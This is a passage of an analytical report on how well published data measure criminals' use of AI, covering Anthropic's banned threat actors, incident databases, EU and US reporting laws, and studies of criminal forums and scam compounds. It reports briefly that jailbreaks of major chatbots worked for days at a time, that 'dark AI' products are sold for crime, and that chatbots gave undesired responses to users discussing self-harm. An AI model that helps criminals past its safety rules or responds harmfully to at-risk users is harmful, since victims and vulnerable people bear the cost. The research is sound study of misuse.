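The most useful published data on criminals' use of AI come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They cover 793 "threat actors" whom the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, combines these data with records of more than 22,000 data breaches from almost a hundred contributors in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

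Anthropic matched each actor's requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon then checked how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. It cautioned that this conclusion might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

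These data can measure use but not uplift. We know what the median actor asked about, but not how many of the 15 techniques that actor had already mastered, how many of the attacks worked or whether anybody lost money. The 55 existing programs are relevant to the baseline because they show that criminals had other ways to do the same thing. But a program is an alternative only for someone who can find, run and adapt it. A beginner might gain a lot from help with a famous technique, while an expert might gain nothing from help with an obscure one.

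ATT&CK also limits what anyone could have found, because it lists techniques that attackers have already used. Matching requests to the list will hardly ever reveal a new one. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis, reports that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that carries out successive stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. Guru and colleagues think that using such agents is what sets the most dangerous actors apart.

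Verizon's breach records come closer to a test of outcomes. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a victim's systems, and the year before, Verizon found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as the previous year. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

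This is reasonable but weak evidence, because a share of breaches can stay constant while the number rises, and email filters may have improved at the same time. Verizon also notes that AI could have made fraud against individuals more successful, which its breach data don't cover.

Software flaws are the more worrying case. Exploiting them accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and for 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in. But organisations also fell behind with repairs, fully fixing only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38%. The median organisation had 16 to fix, up from 11. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on big extortion and espionage campaigns, which could have changed the mix of breaches. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the report doesn't separate its effect from these other factors.

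The 31% in Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) counts every break-in through a software flaw, with or without AI, but several headlines linked all of these breaches to AI. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, puts AI-assisted exploitation and cyberattacks in 31% of recent breaches. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* made much the same mistake, as did Devdiscourse's headline on a news agency story, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents*. Verizon's own web page says generative AI is now bolstering 15 attack techniques, but 15 is the figure for the median actor, and Guru and colleagues counted 482 techniques across all the accounts.

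### Two readings of the same accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a slightly larger set of 832 accounts, covering one more month. Their tone is more alarmed than Verizon's. Anthropic introduced the results by saying that malicious actors are using AI in ways "that make them more dangerous".

The main evidence is a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds up how threatening the actor looks, how much Claude helped with the actor's requests, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Because the score is a sum, an account can score highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues designed it this way to catch people who had built working malicious software but not yet used it. They say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

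They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose Claude has 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier malicious users in both halves of the year. If Anthropic catches a fifth of each group in the first half, a third of the accounts it bans are riskier ones. If it then catches 51% of the riskier users and still a fifth of the others, that share rises to 56%, even though no user has changed their behaviour.

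However, the requests themselves also shifted. Fewer involved writing malicious software from scratch, and more involved work inside a network that the attacker had already entered, such as looking for user accounts. This may well be a real change, but it doesn't show what these people would have done without Claude. The sample is also a poor guide to criminals in general. Anthropic picked the 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned because it had enough detail about them, and that probably favours people who asked for a lot of help. The median of 15 or 16 techniques could therefore be too high.

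We could learn more about uplift from bans than from the requests. If Anthropic shared the dates of its bans with a security firm that was tracking the same attackers' servers, the firm could see whether they attacked less after being banned, compared with attackers Anthropic hadn't yet caught. This would measure Claude's uplift over the attackers' next-best option, which might be another company's model, rather than the uplift from AI as a whole.

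### Why the reports are still worth reading

These reports are the only records of much of this activity. The police don't see what people type into chatbots, and victims rarely know that an attacker used one. If AI companies stopped publishing what they find, we would have only rumors from forums and evidence from the occasional seized laptop.

Some of the disclosures also run against the company's interest. Anthropic reported that 80% of the actors in its study had misused Claude Code, one of its main products. But reports of foiled hackers advertise a powerful model and a vigilant company, so the incentives are mixed. Security sellers are easier to trust when they play the threat down. Verizon told customers that they didn't need to reinvent their defences today, and Sophos (2026), another security firm, says that AI adds scale and better language to deceptions that already worked without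 it.

Many of these companies explain at least part of their methods. Verizon prints the number of cases behind its charts and shows the margin of error on many of them. Guru and colleagues describe how they chose the accounts and built the score, and Chainalysis warns that its totals will change. Even the MIT Sloan paper printed its list of gangs with a source for each, so outsiders could criticize it in detail within a few days, which they couldn't have done with a bare percentage in a press release.

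### A short test for any such figure

These questions would have caught most of the errors above, and a reader can often answer them in ten minutes:

1. Who published the figure first, and does the original wording match the version you read?
2. What did they count: attacks, attackers, messages, files or money?
3. What made a case count as AI, and did anyone check individual cases?
4. What is the total, or for a growth rate, the starting amount? Did the company's customers or detection tools change in between?
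5. If the figure compares criminals with and without AI, would the two groups have done equally well before AI?
6. Does the company sell something that the figure makes more attractive?

A bad answer to the last question is only a reason to check the others more carefully. A count of money with a clear definition of AI and a known total is enough to calculate the share of losses involving AI. It gives the relative risk only if criminals who don't use AI are a fair comparison, which hasn't been established for Chainalysis's figure of 4.5.

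## AI incident databases and incident-reporting laws

A newspaper story about the bail fraud could become an entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, or in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. By about mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which could plausibly have led to harm but hadn't. Unlike the FBI's keyword search, both databases have written rules about the part AI must have played.

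### How a news story becomes an incident

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) review stories that people submit. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and most contributors send in articles they happen to read. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. AI must also have helped to cause the harm, so editors ask whether it would probably have happened in substantially the same way without AI. Deliberate misuse counts, and the victim need not lose money. For example, editors can record a near harm if a bank employee steps in just before a victim of voice cloning makes a transfer.

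The phrase "in substantially the same way" makes the test easier to pass than it looks. A human mimic might have taken the same $15,000 from the father, but an editor could reasonably treat that as a different fraud and record the real one as an AI incident. The database would then contain a loss that AI didn't increase. Editors also work from published sources, and Atherton and McGregor stress that the AIID records allegations without ruling on them.

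The OECD monitor uses a news service called Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model writes each entry's title and summary from three of the articles. An event counts as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm "directly or indirectly". The definition doesn't depend on what would have happened without AI, and the OECD doesn't verify the stories. This helps explain how the monitor came to list AI as the cause of the entire 1,400% rise in impersonation scams that Chainalysis reported.

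The strictest published rule comes from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It requires a clear chain of events from the AI to a harm that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. The rule excludes a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to set its brakes after maintenance. It includes the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software was slow to recognise her. The rule also covers harm from criminal misuse of AI.

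Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET's researchers applied these ideas to nearly 300 AIID incidents, and then stopped. For each incident, they answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the technology's behaviour was directly linked to the harm. Their coding instructions are a little looser than the definition, since a "yes" requires only that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had behaved differently. The sector chart in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* adds up to 268 incidents, of which 174 met CSET's definition of AI harm. An incident could fail for reasons other than causation, such as not involving a system that CSET counted as AI, but a researcher who counts every entry as a harm caused by AI will overcount.

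A strict rule can't make up for weak evidence. For example, Hoffmann and Frase list a 2019 "deep fake-enabled scam" against a British firm as an example of financial loss. This is presumably the "Johannes" case, in which the evidence of cloning was weak.

### Why the number of entries rises

Suppose that criminals make a million calls with cloned voices in one year, that one call in 1,000 succeeds, and that newspapers report 1% of the successful frauds. A database that picked up every story would gain ten entries. If it gains 30 the next year, the criminals may have made three times as many calls, the calls may have succeeded three times as often, or newspapers may have reported three times the share of frauds. The database would also gain 30 entries if the number of calls doubled, the success rate halved and the share reported tripled, even though the number of victims stayed the same.

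Press coverage is only one of the filters between a harm and a database entry. In the six steps that Mengesha and colleagues describe, someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's role, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of all cases passed each step, one in 64 would reach the database, so small improvements at several steps could raise the count a lot. Some victims' cases are also more likely to get through than others. When Hoffmann and Frase checked the AIID in March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English.

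The OECD's software can also turn one harm into several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may treat a later story about a lawsuit or an arrest as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

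The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024. It is reclassifying the earlier entries, but until it finishes, a chart that spans that date may show a jump caused by the new software.

### Counting harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these effects. The analyst first writes a precise "monitoring question" that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For the bail fraud, the question might be "Among American adults who receive a call in a cloned voice, how many send money in a calendar year?" "Is voice fraud getting worse?" is too vague because it could refer to calls, victims or dollars, and each could move in a different direction.

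The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in each of two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. An authoritative source that measures the quantity directly.
2. Several partial sources combined, such as a survey and a company's user numbers.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Incident databases mostly provide a minimum estimate of harm in the second tier. We can be no more confident in the final answer than in the weaker of the two estimates, so even a perfect count of victims is of little use without a decent estimate of attempts.

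Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure. The harm is then classified by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. It is "escalating" if both rise, "receding" if both fall, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises. The analyst also gives a range for each estimate, and a computer draws many possible values from these ranges to work out how likely each category is. When a trend is nearly flat or its direction is unclear, the probability shifts to a fifth category, "unclassifiable".

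Self-driving cars are the best case for this method. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and it recorded 537 relevant ones in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The computer gave a 91% probability to "mitigating".

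The 2025 mileage is the least reliable part of the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues took the total distance driven by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled it up using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. The higher figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, which would understate its share of mileage if its cars crash less often per mile than others. Using either figure alone still gives a lower crash rate for 2025 than for 2024, about 4.4 crashes per million miles with 49% and 7.5 with 68%.

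To know whether self-driving cars prevent crashes, we would need to compare the falling rate with the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads, which is the no-AI baseline. Mengesha and colleagues likewise say that a full analysis should subtract the harm avoided by replacing human drivers. The same applies to fraud. If cloned voices succeeded in 3% of calls last year and 2% this year, while human mimics succeed in only 1%, AI would still double a gang's takings per call this year.

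### Where the method breaks down

The method gave a clear direction in only two of the five cases that Mengesha and colleagues work through:

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 | 57 to 187 million miles | Mitigating |
| Chatbots failing users who talk about self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 to 4 million conversations | 4 to 12 million conversations | Mitigating |
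| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition, 2022 to 2024 | No reliable estimate | 24% to 27% of US jurisdictions using it | Unclassifiable |
| AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams, 2024 to 2025 | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The chatbot result is much weaker than the one for cars, and the computed probability of "mitigating" was only 59%. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that all chatbots resemble ChatGPT, and multiplied the number of American users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share who show signs of suicidal planning each week. They then applied OpenAI's rates of undesired responses, which fell from about 60% to 8% between 2024 and the end of 2025. But OpenAI measured those rates on "challenging" conversations, so they are probably too high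 for ordinary ones.

The method can also fail when nobody intends the harm, as in the facial recognition case, because local police forces don't systematically publish how often they search for a face. Deliberate crime is harder still to measure this way, because criminals don't disclose how many people they tried to defraud, whereas a car company knows how far its cars have driven.

The AIID had 13 entries on deepfake investment scams in 2024 and 21 in 2025, a rise of about 60%. The estimated number of victims was between 13 and 1,101 in 2024 and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025, so the upper estimate rose almost 900-fold.

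These estimates come from a script that gives a language model each entry's title, description and alleged parties, and has it estimate the lowest and highest number of people harmed. The script then adds up the numbers, giving every entry equal weight. This works well enough if each entry is about one victim, but some entries are composites, or stories about a whole pattern of harm. In the chatbot case, 12 matching entries in 2025 produced an estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, compared with two in 2024. Two composites account for nearly all of the jump. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is weak evidence of how many of them the chatbot harmed.

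Mengesha and colleagues don't say which entries produced the 970,166, but composites probably explain it too. If 20 entries described one victim each and the last described an advertising campaign that reached 970,000 people, the total would be about that size even if hardly anyone who saw the advertisements had paid. Most of the people counted as harmed would then only have been exposed to the scam.

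Composites also weaken Mengesha and colleagues' claim that a database provides a "hard lower bound" on harm. That claim holds only if each entry describes a separate harm and is right about the role of AI. The 13 or 23 victims in the lower estimates may be close to a true minimum, but confirming that would require reading the entries.

They also looked for better evidence outside the databases. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, but most don't record whether the scammer used a deepfake. For exposure, they found only security companies' growth figures, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake attempts against call centres. They suspect that attempts are growing faster than victims, which would mean people are getting better at spotting these scams. They were right not to classify the trend from the companies' growth figures, which have many of the problems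 described in the previous section.

The denominator should be the number of people criminals targeted, and even a rough estimate of that would be more useful than a precise count of internet users. An analyst could avoid abstaining by dividing by the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that number hardly changes from year to year, so the result would just reproduce the trend in victims. Mengesha and colleagues say they could classify voice-clone fraud only with a denominator of this kind, which they call "rather weak", and their appendix doesn't include the calculation.

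### What the counts can support

Some researchers nevertheless interpret a rise in recorded cases as a rise in crime. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analysed 167 documented cases of fraud involving AI or deepfakes from 2019 to 2025. It found a sharp increase after 2022, when generative AI tools became publicly available, and a shift from companies to individuals as victims. AI-enabled fraud probably did increase, because the tools became cheap and easy to use. But journalists also became much more interested in AI, and 167 cases is a tiny sample when the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025 alone. The shift in victims could have occurred because reporters began to cover fraud against individuals as well as companies, even if criminals' targets stayed the same.

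The study also cites China as evidence that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI-enabled fraud. Regulation may well have helped, but a fall in documented cases could also mean that the press reported a smaller share of cases.

Mengesha and colleagues think comparing two periods is safer than relying on a single total, because a steady bias cancels out. For example, if newspapers report 1% of frauds every year, twice as many stories means twice as many frauds. But the assumption that the reporting rate stays constant is hard to defend for the years after ChatGPT's release, which matter most here.

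Atherton and McGregor warn against treating the AIID as a census or using its counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. They also point out that totals for a company or type of system can change when editors merge or relabel old records. The entries are more useful as a collection of cases. A well-documented entry can show that a type of fraud is possible and how criminals carried it out, and its sources may name a court or police force with better evidence. Researchers can also use a large set of entries to decide what a victim survey should ask about.

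### What the law requires companies to report

Crash reports give a usable count because a regulator demands them, so reporting laws might do the same for other AI harms. The EU and two American states have passed such laws:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authorities |
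| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, defined in the same way | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same as in California | New York State |

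None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In the EU, the reports also go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them. A researcher would probably learn little about trends from these reports unless the authorities chose to release figures.

Under *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, a company must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a fault or incident as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. A fraud with a cloned voice might pass this test even if a human mimic would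 have got the same money, because the concrete form of the harm would have been different. The general deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the rules' start date.

For the most powerful general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that similar incidents in future, even large ones, may not be.

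An ordinary AI-assisted fraud would almost certainly go unreported under all of these laws. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, and an ordinary voice-cloning service would not usually be one. Even if it were, the draft guidance describes serious harm to property mainly as damage to objects, which should leave the object unfit for its purpose and cost more than 5% of the purchase price. The fraud took $15,000 from the father but damaged no object. Article 55 might cover the chatbot that wrote the gang's script, but the company behind it would need to learn of the fraud, connect it to its model and decide that a loss of this size was serious. California's threshold for financial damage is $1 billion from a single incident, nearly 67,000 times the father's loss.

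Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies that must report usually can't see the harm. A self-driving car company knows when its car has hit something, but a voice-cloning company doesn't see what happens after a voice is cloned. A useful duty to report AI-assisted fraud would have to cover those who see the losses, such as banks and the police, and they would need a way to tell whether a voice was cloned.

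## Evidence from criminal forums and markets

The gang behind the bail fraud knows things that no bank, insurer or AI company can see, such as where it got its cloning software and whether the software made any difference. Gangs rarely explain themselves to researchers, but many criminals ask for advice and complain about faulty tools on public forums, and buy and sell in channels on the messaging app Telegram. Researchers can use these posts and sales to learn who uses AI, for which tasks, and whether beginners can now do things that used to take skill, but not how much victims lost. They also see little of private groups or government hackers, who have little reason to ask strangers for help.

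### How to read 100 million posts

Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde conducted the largest study of this kind. They started with 100 million posts from CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection that goes back more than 15 years, but their findings are based on far fewer. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model", and kept a whole thread if even one post matched. This left 97,895 threads that started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

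From these, the researchers picked 3,203 threads to read closely: 300 at random, 300 spread across topics identified by computer, and 2,603 a language model had flagged as being about programming or hacking with AI. One of the two readers also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

The flagged threads alone would have given a false picture, because the language model had instructions to look for programming, and other uses of AI were far more common in the random threads. The model also labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. These would have been the most direct evidence of uplift in the collection, but the model's finer labels were nearly always wrong, and the researchers ignored them. Their conclusions about skill therefore depend on the judgement of two readers.

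### What forum users gained from AI

Forum users were very interested in "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as willing to help with crime. They asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack or built a working tool this way. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Buyers also have less choice than the number of products on sale suggests. An earlier study by Lin and others, which Hughes and colleagues summarise, found only eight services underlying the 212 criminal AI services it examined.

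Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. One user tried ten scripts from the internet for downloading emails, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. Others pointed out that a beginner wouldn't know which part of a faulty program to fix, or even what to ask. Many of the success stories came from lawful jobs and hobbies.

Criminals also found it harder to get forbidden help from the big companies' chatbots. After late 2024, a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a chatbot's safety rules) usually worked for a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the safety rules slow criminals down, even though determined people get past them. The forums therefore show what criminals gained from AI with those rules in place. Without the rules, criminals might have gained much more from the same models.

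AI made a bigger difference to schemes that earn very little per attempt and depend on volume. In search-engine fraud, people fill websites with worthless articles, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. They now generate the articles with chatbots but still edit them heavily to avoid penalties from Google. Others mass-produce e-books or run large numbers of fake social media accounts, often earning a few hundred dollars a week.

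Romance scammers used AI to hold more conversations at once, to make a smaller number more convincing, and to get fake accounts through identity checks. One seller of sexual content described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making a live deepfake video call. He thought the voice helped people trust him. His opinion of his own methods is about the strongest evidence in the forums that AI raised the success rate.

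Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 10, 2026, and read another 575 threads. They found that forum users had taken up Claude for programming in large numbers from January onwards, as the software industry was doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Users also commonly announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they made no money, and some were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. AI use had clearly risen a lot among these people, but their earnings apparently had not.

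### Effects on crime that no AI label would catch

Some forum users blame AI for their falling income. Google's AI summaries answer questions at the top of the results page, so fewer people click through to spam sites. Romance scammers think lonely people are turning to chatbots for company, and that the remaining targets have become wary of anything that looks automated. Some now advise each other to advertise that a real woman is answering the messages.

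The formula for records that mention AI would miss these effects because it starts from losses that involved AI. A man who spends his evenings with a chatbot, and so never meets the scammer, appears in no fraud record. Only a comparison of total losses with and without AI would include the loss he avoided, and only if the baseline removes everyone's AI, not just the criminals'.

AI could also increase crime without any criminal using it. Forum users report that freelance programming work is becoming scarce, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that job losses may turn out to be the most important way AI changes cybercrime, by pushing skilled programmers into it. If a programmer loses his job to AI and turns to fraud without using AI, then AI caused the fraud, but even a perfect investigation of the crime would find no AI involved.

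### A gang in a box, or the same gang with a chatbot

Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes between which cybercrime might develop. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, AI agents would do most of a gang's work, and one person could buy the whole operation as a package and leave it running. In "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding" (asking a chatbot for a program in plain language and paying little attention to the code), criminals would program faster and need fewer staff, and beginners would flood the market with shoddy tools, but cybercrime would otherwise work as it does now.

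The two scenarios would look very different in loss data. With gangs in a box, the number of attempts could grow enormously, until the gangs ran short of victims or started fighting each other for infected computers. With vibercrime, AI could be involved in nearly every offence while losses hardly changed.

So far, the researchers have found something closer to vibercrime. The nearest thing to the other scenario is the contest between bot operators and the big platforms, in which both sides use automation. One sign of this contest is growing discussion of racks of real mobile phones, which operators use to make bots look like people. The researchers advise industry and the police not to panic.

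### Talk about AI on Dread

Dread is a discussion forum on the dark web, which people can reach only with anonymity software such as Tor. For *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written in nine Dread communities between February 2018 and January 2026. To choose the communities, they started with the main fraud community and listed the 20 others its members mentioned most, then dropped general communities, support channels for criminal marketplaces and very quiet communities.

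They then assigned each community to one of six stages of a fraud and counted the posts and comments that contained any of 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

| Stage | Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
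| Technique | Fraud methods, refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake and forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only eight of the 1,102 mentions are in the last two stages. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has saturated the communities that build up knowledge but has largely not affected the operational stages.

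The last two stages account for only eight of the 1,102 mentions of AI, partly because they contain less than 5% of the posts and comments. If their members had mentioned AI as often as those of the other communities outside hacking, there would have been about 25 mentions. They therefore mentioned AI about a third as often, though this difference is based on a handful of posts. The rate of mentions also doesn't fall steadily from the early stages to the late ones. Forgers mentioned AI about as often as people discussing fraud methods, and twice as often as people trading card data. The hacking community mentioned AI more often than the others, but even there 99% of posts and comments contain none of the terms.

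The choice of terms also affects the count. The published list includes many product names, but not "AI" alone or the Chinese model DeepSeek, which some users in the CrimeBB study considered less restricted than American models. A post saying "I got AI to do the letter to the bank" would not count. The list does include "KYC verification", the identity check that banks make on new customers, which fraudsters can discuss without having AI in mind.

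Sundriyal and colleagues also estimate how long AI takes to spread from one stage to the next. The first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction stage came after 27 months. They suggest that the police could treat the early stages as a warning system. That may be sensible, but the delays are based on the first of three posts in one stage and the first of five in the other, so either could easily have been a year longer or shorter.

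### What scam compounds buy

Bosses in Southeast Asia's scam compounds supply their workers with software, so the workers don't need forums to find it. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the non-profit C4ADS, examined tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. KT Smart Translation handles chats in more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps a scammer play a part, for instance by supplying professional jargon. Another program manages conversations on 15 platforms from one screen and drafts the replies. A third gives employers AI-written reports on what their workers are doing.

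C4ADS also inspected the programs' code where it could, so there is good evidence that they contain AI. It is less certain that the makers built them for criminals, and Di Girolamo says only that this is likely. The sellers advertised them to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and Alibaba's cloud marketplace listed two of them. Some customers may have been ordinary companies, so even a full list of sales would not give the number of scammers using them.

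AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) gives a rare count of one scammer's attempts. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar, posed online as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. Measuring uplift would also require the same figure for a worker doing the same job before AI and the other software arrived, along with the number of people who paid. If the earlier figure were 10,000, AI and the other software would have multiplied attempts by five.

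AP also reports a TRM Labs analysis showing that scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. That total includes whatever they would have stolen without the tools.

Criminals also buy live deepfakes. In 404 Media's *'HELLO BOSS'*, a reporter tests Haotian AI, a program that swaps the user's face for someone else's during video calls. He sees his own face on a stranger, and it stays convincing even when the stranger pinches his cheek and covers his nose. According to Huxiu's *崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, a year's use costs $1,998. Nearly 2,000 people have bought the program, and its cryptocurrency wallet has received over $4 million since October 2023.

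These prices are weak evidence of uplift, though stronger than most signs of adoption. A scammer who pays $1,998 for a year's licence presumably expects to gain at least that much from the software, but the gain could be a saving. If a gang used to pay a woman $500 a month to appear on video calls, the software would save it about $4,000 a year after the licence fee, without increasing victims' losses. The payments also come to about $2,000 per buyer over more than two years, or roughly one annual licence each. Unless the price was lower at first, most buyers don't seem to have renewed, which would be strange if the software was very profitable for them.

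Falling prices for fake nude images could also be a sign that the safety rules on public image generators are working less well, since people pay for such images when they can't easily make them. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge. In 2023, one seller offered the images at $1 each.

Interviews in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) suggest that fake faces and voices are already routine in romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds up a relationship and then proposes a fake investment. Scammers use them, for example, in a short video call to "prove" that they are real. The paper classes automated greetings and chats as emerging, and its interviewees reported no scam that AI ran from start to finish. The researchers expect police pressure on scam compounds to make full automation more attractive. If so, the share of scams involving AI would rise because police had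 closed compounds, perhaps while total losses fell.

Police cases show criminals using AI earlier in the fraud chain. In 2026, officers in the Chinese city of Jiaozhou broke up a network that had bought people's names, identity numbers and photographs for less than $2 a set. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), the group used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, which fooled the face checks on social media apps. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts. AI was probably necessary for passing that many face checks so cheaply. The police account doesn't include how much the buyers of the accounts then stole.

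### Does little talk mean little effect?

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, the forums would show it. Users who had found a method that worked would be selling tools and guides, as they have with earlier methods, and the researchers saw almost no market of that kind for automating the running of a criminal business. The argument is reasonable, but their own data contain a counterexample. Discussion of generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which they think may be because the method worked and people had little left to discuss. Discussion of dark AI also declined, probably because the products disappointed. Since posts can decline after either success or failure, researchers have to read them to find out which occurred.

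Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar sign on Dread that AI has become routine. In the hacking community, where AI comes up most, posts about it drew no more comments than usual, while in the stolen-card community they drew a median of eight, against four for other posts. The researchers say they can't tell whether the silence about AI in the later stages means that it is of little use there, that it hasn't arrived yet, or that people use it without saying so.

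Finding no convincing stories of AI-assisted success on hacking forums is clearly much better evidence about beginners than about organised fraud, because beginners ask questions and boast in public, while the managers of scam compounds don't post on these forums. The percentages below are guesses, but they illustrate the difference. Suppose we start with even odds that AI has turned many beginners into capable hackers. If it had, there might be an 80% chance of finding convincing success stories on the forums, against 10% if it hadn't. Finding none would then lower the probability from 50% to about 18%. Now suppose we start with even odds that AI has doubled the takings of scam compounds. If it had, the chance of reading about it on the forums might be 10% at best, so finding nothing would lower the probability only from 50% to about 47%.

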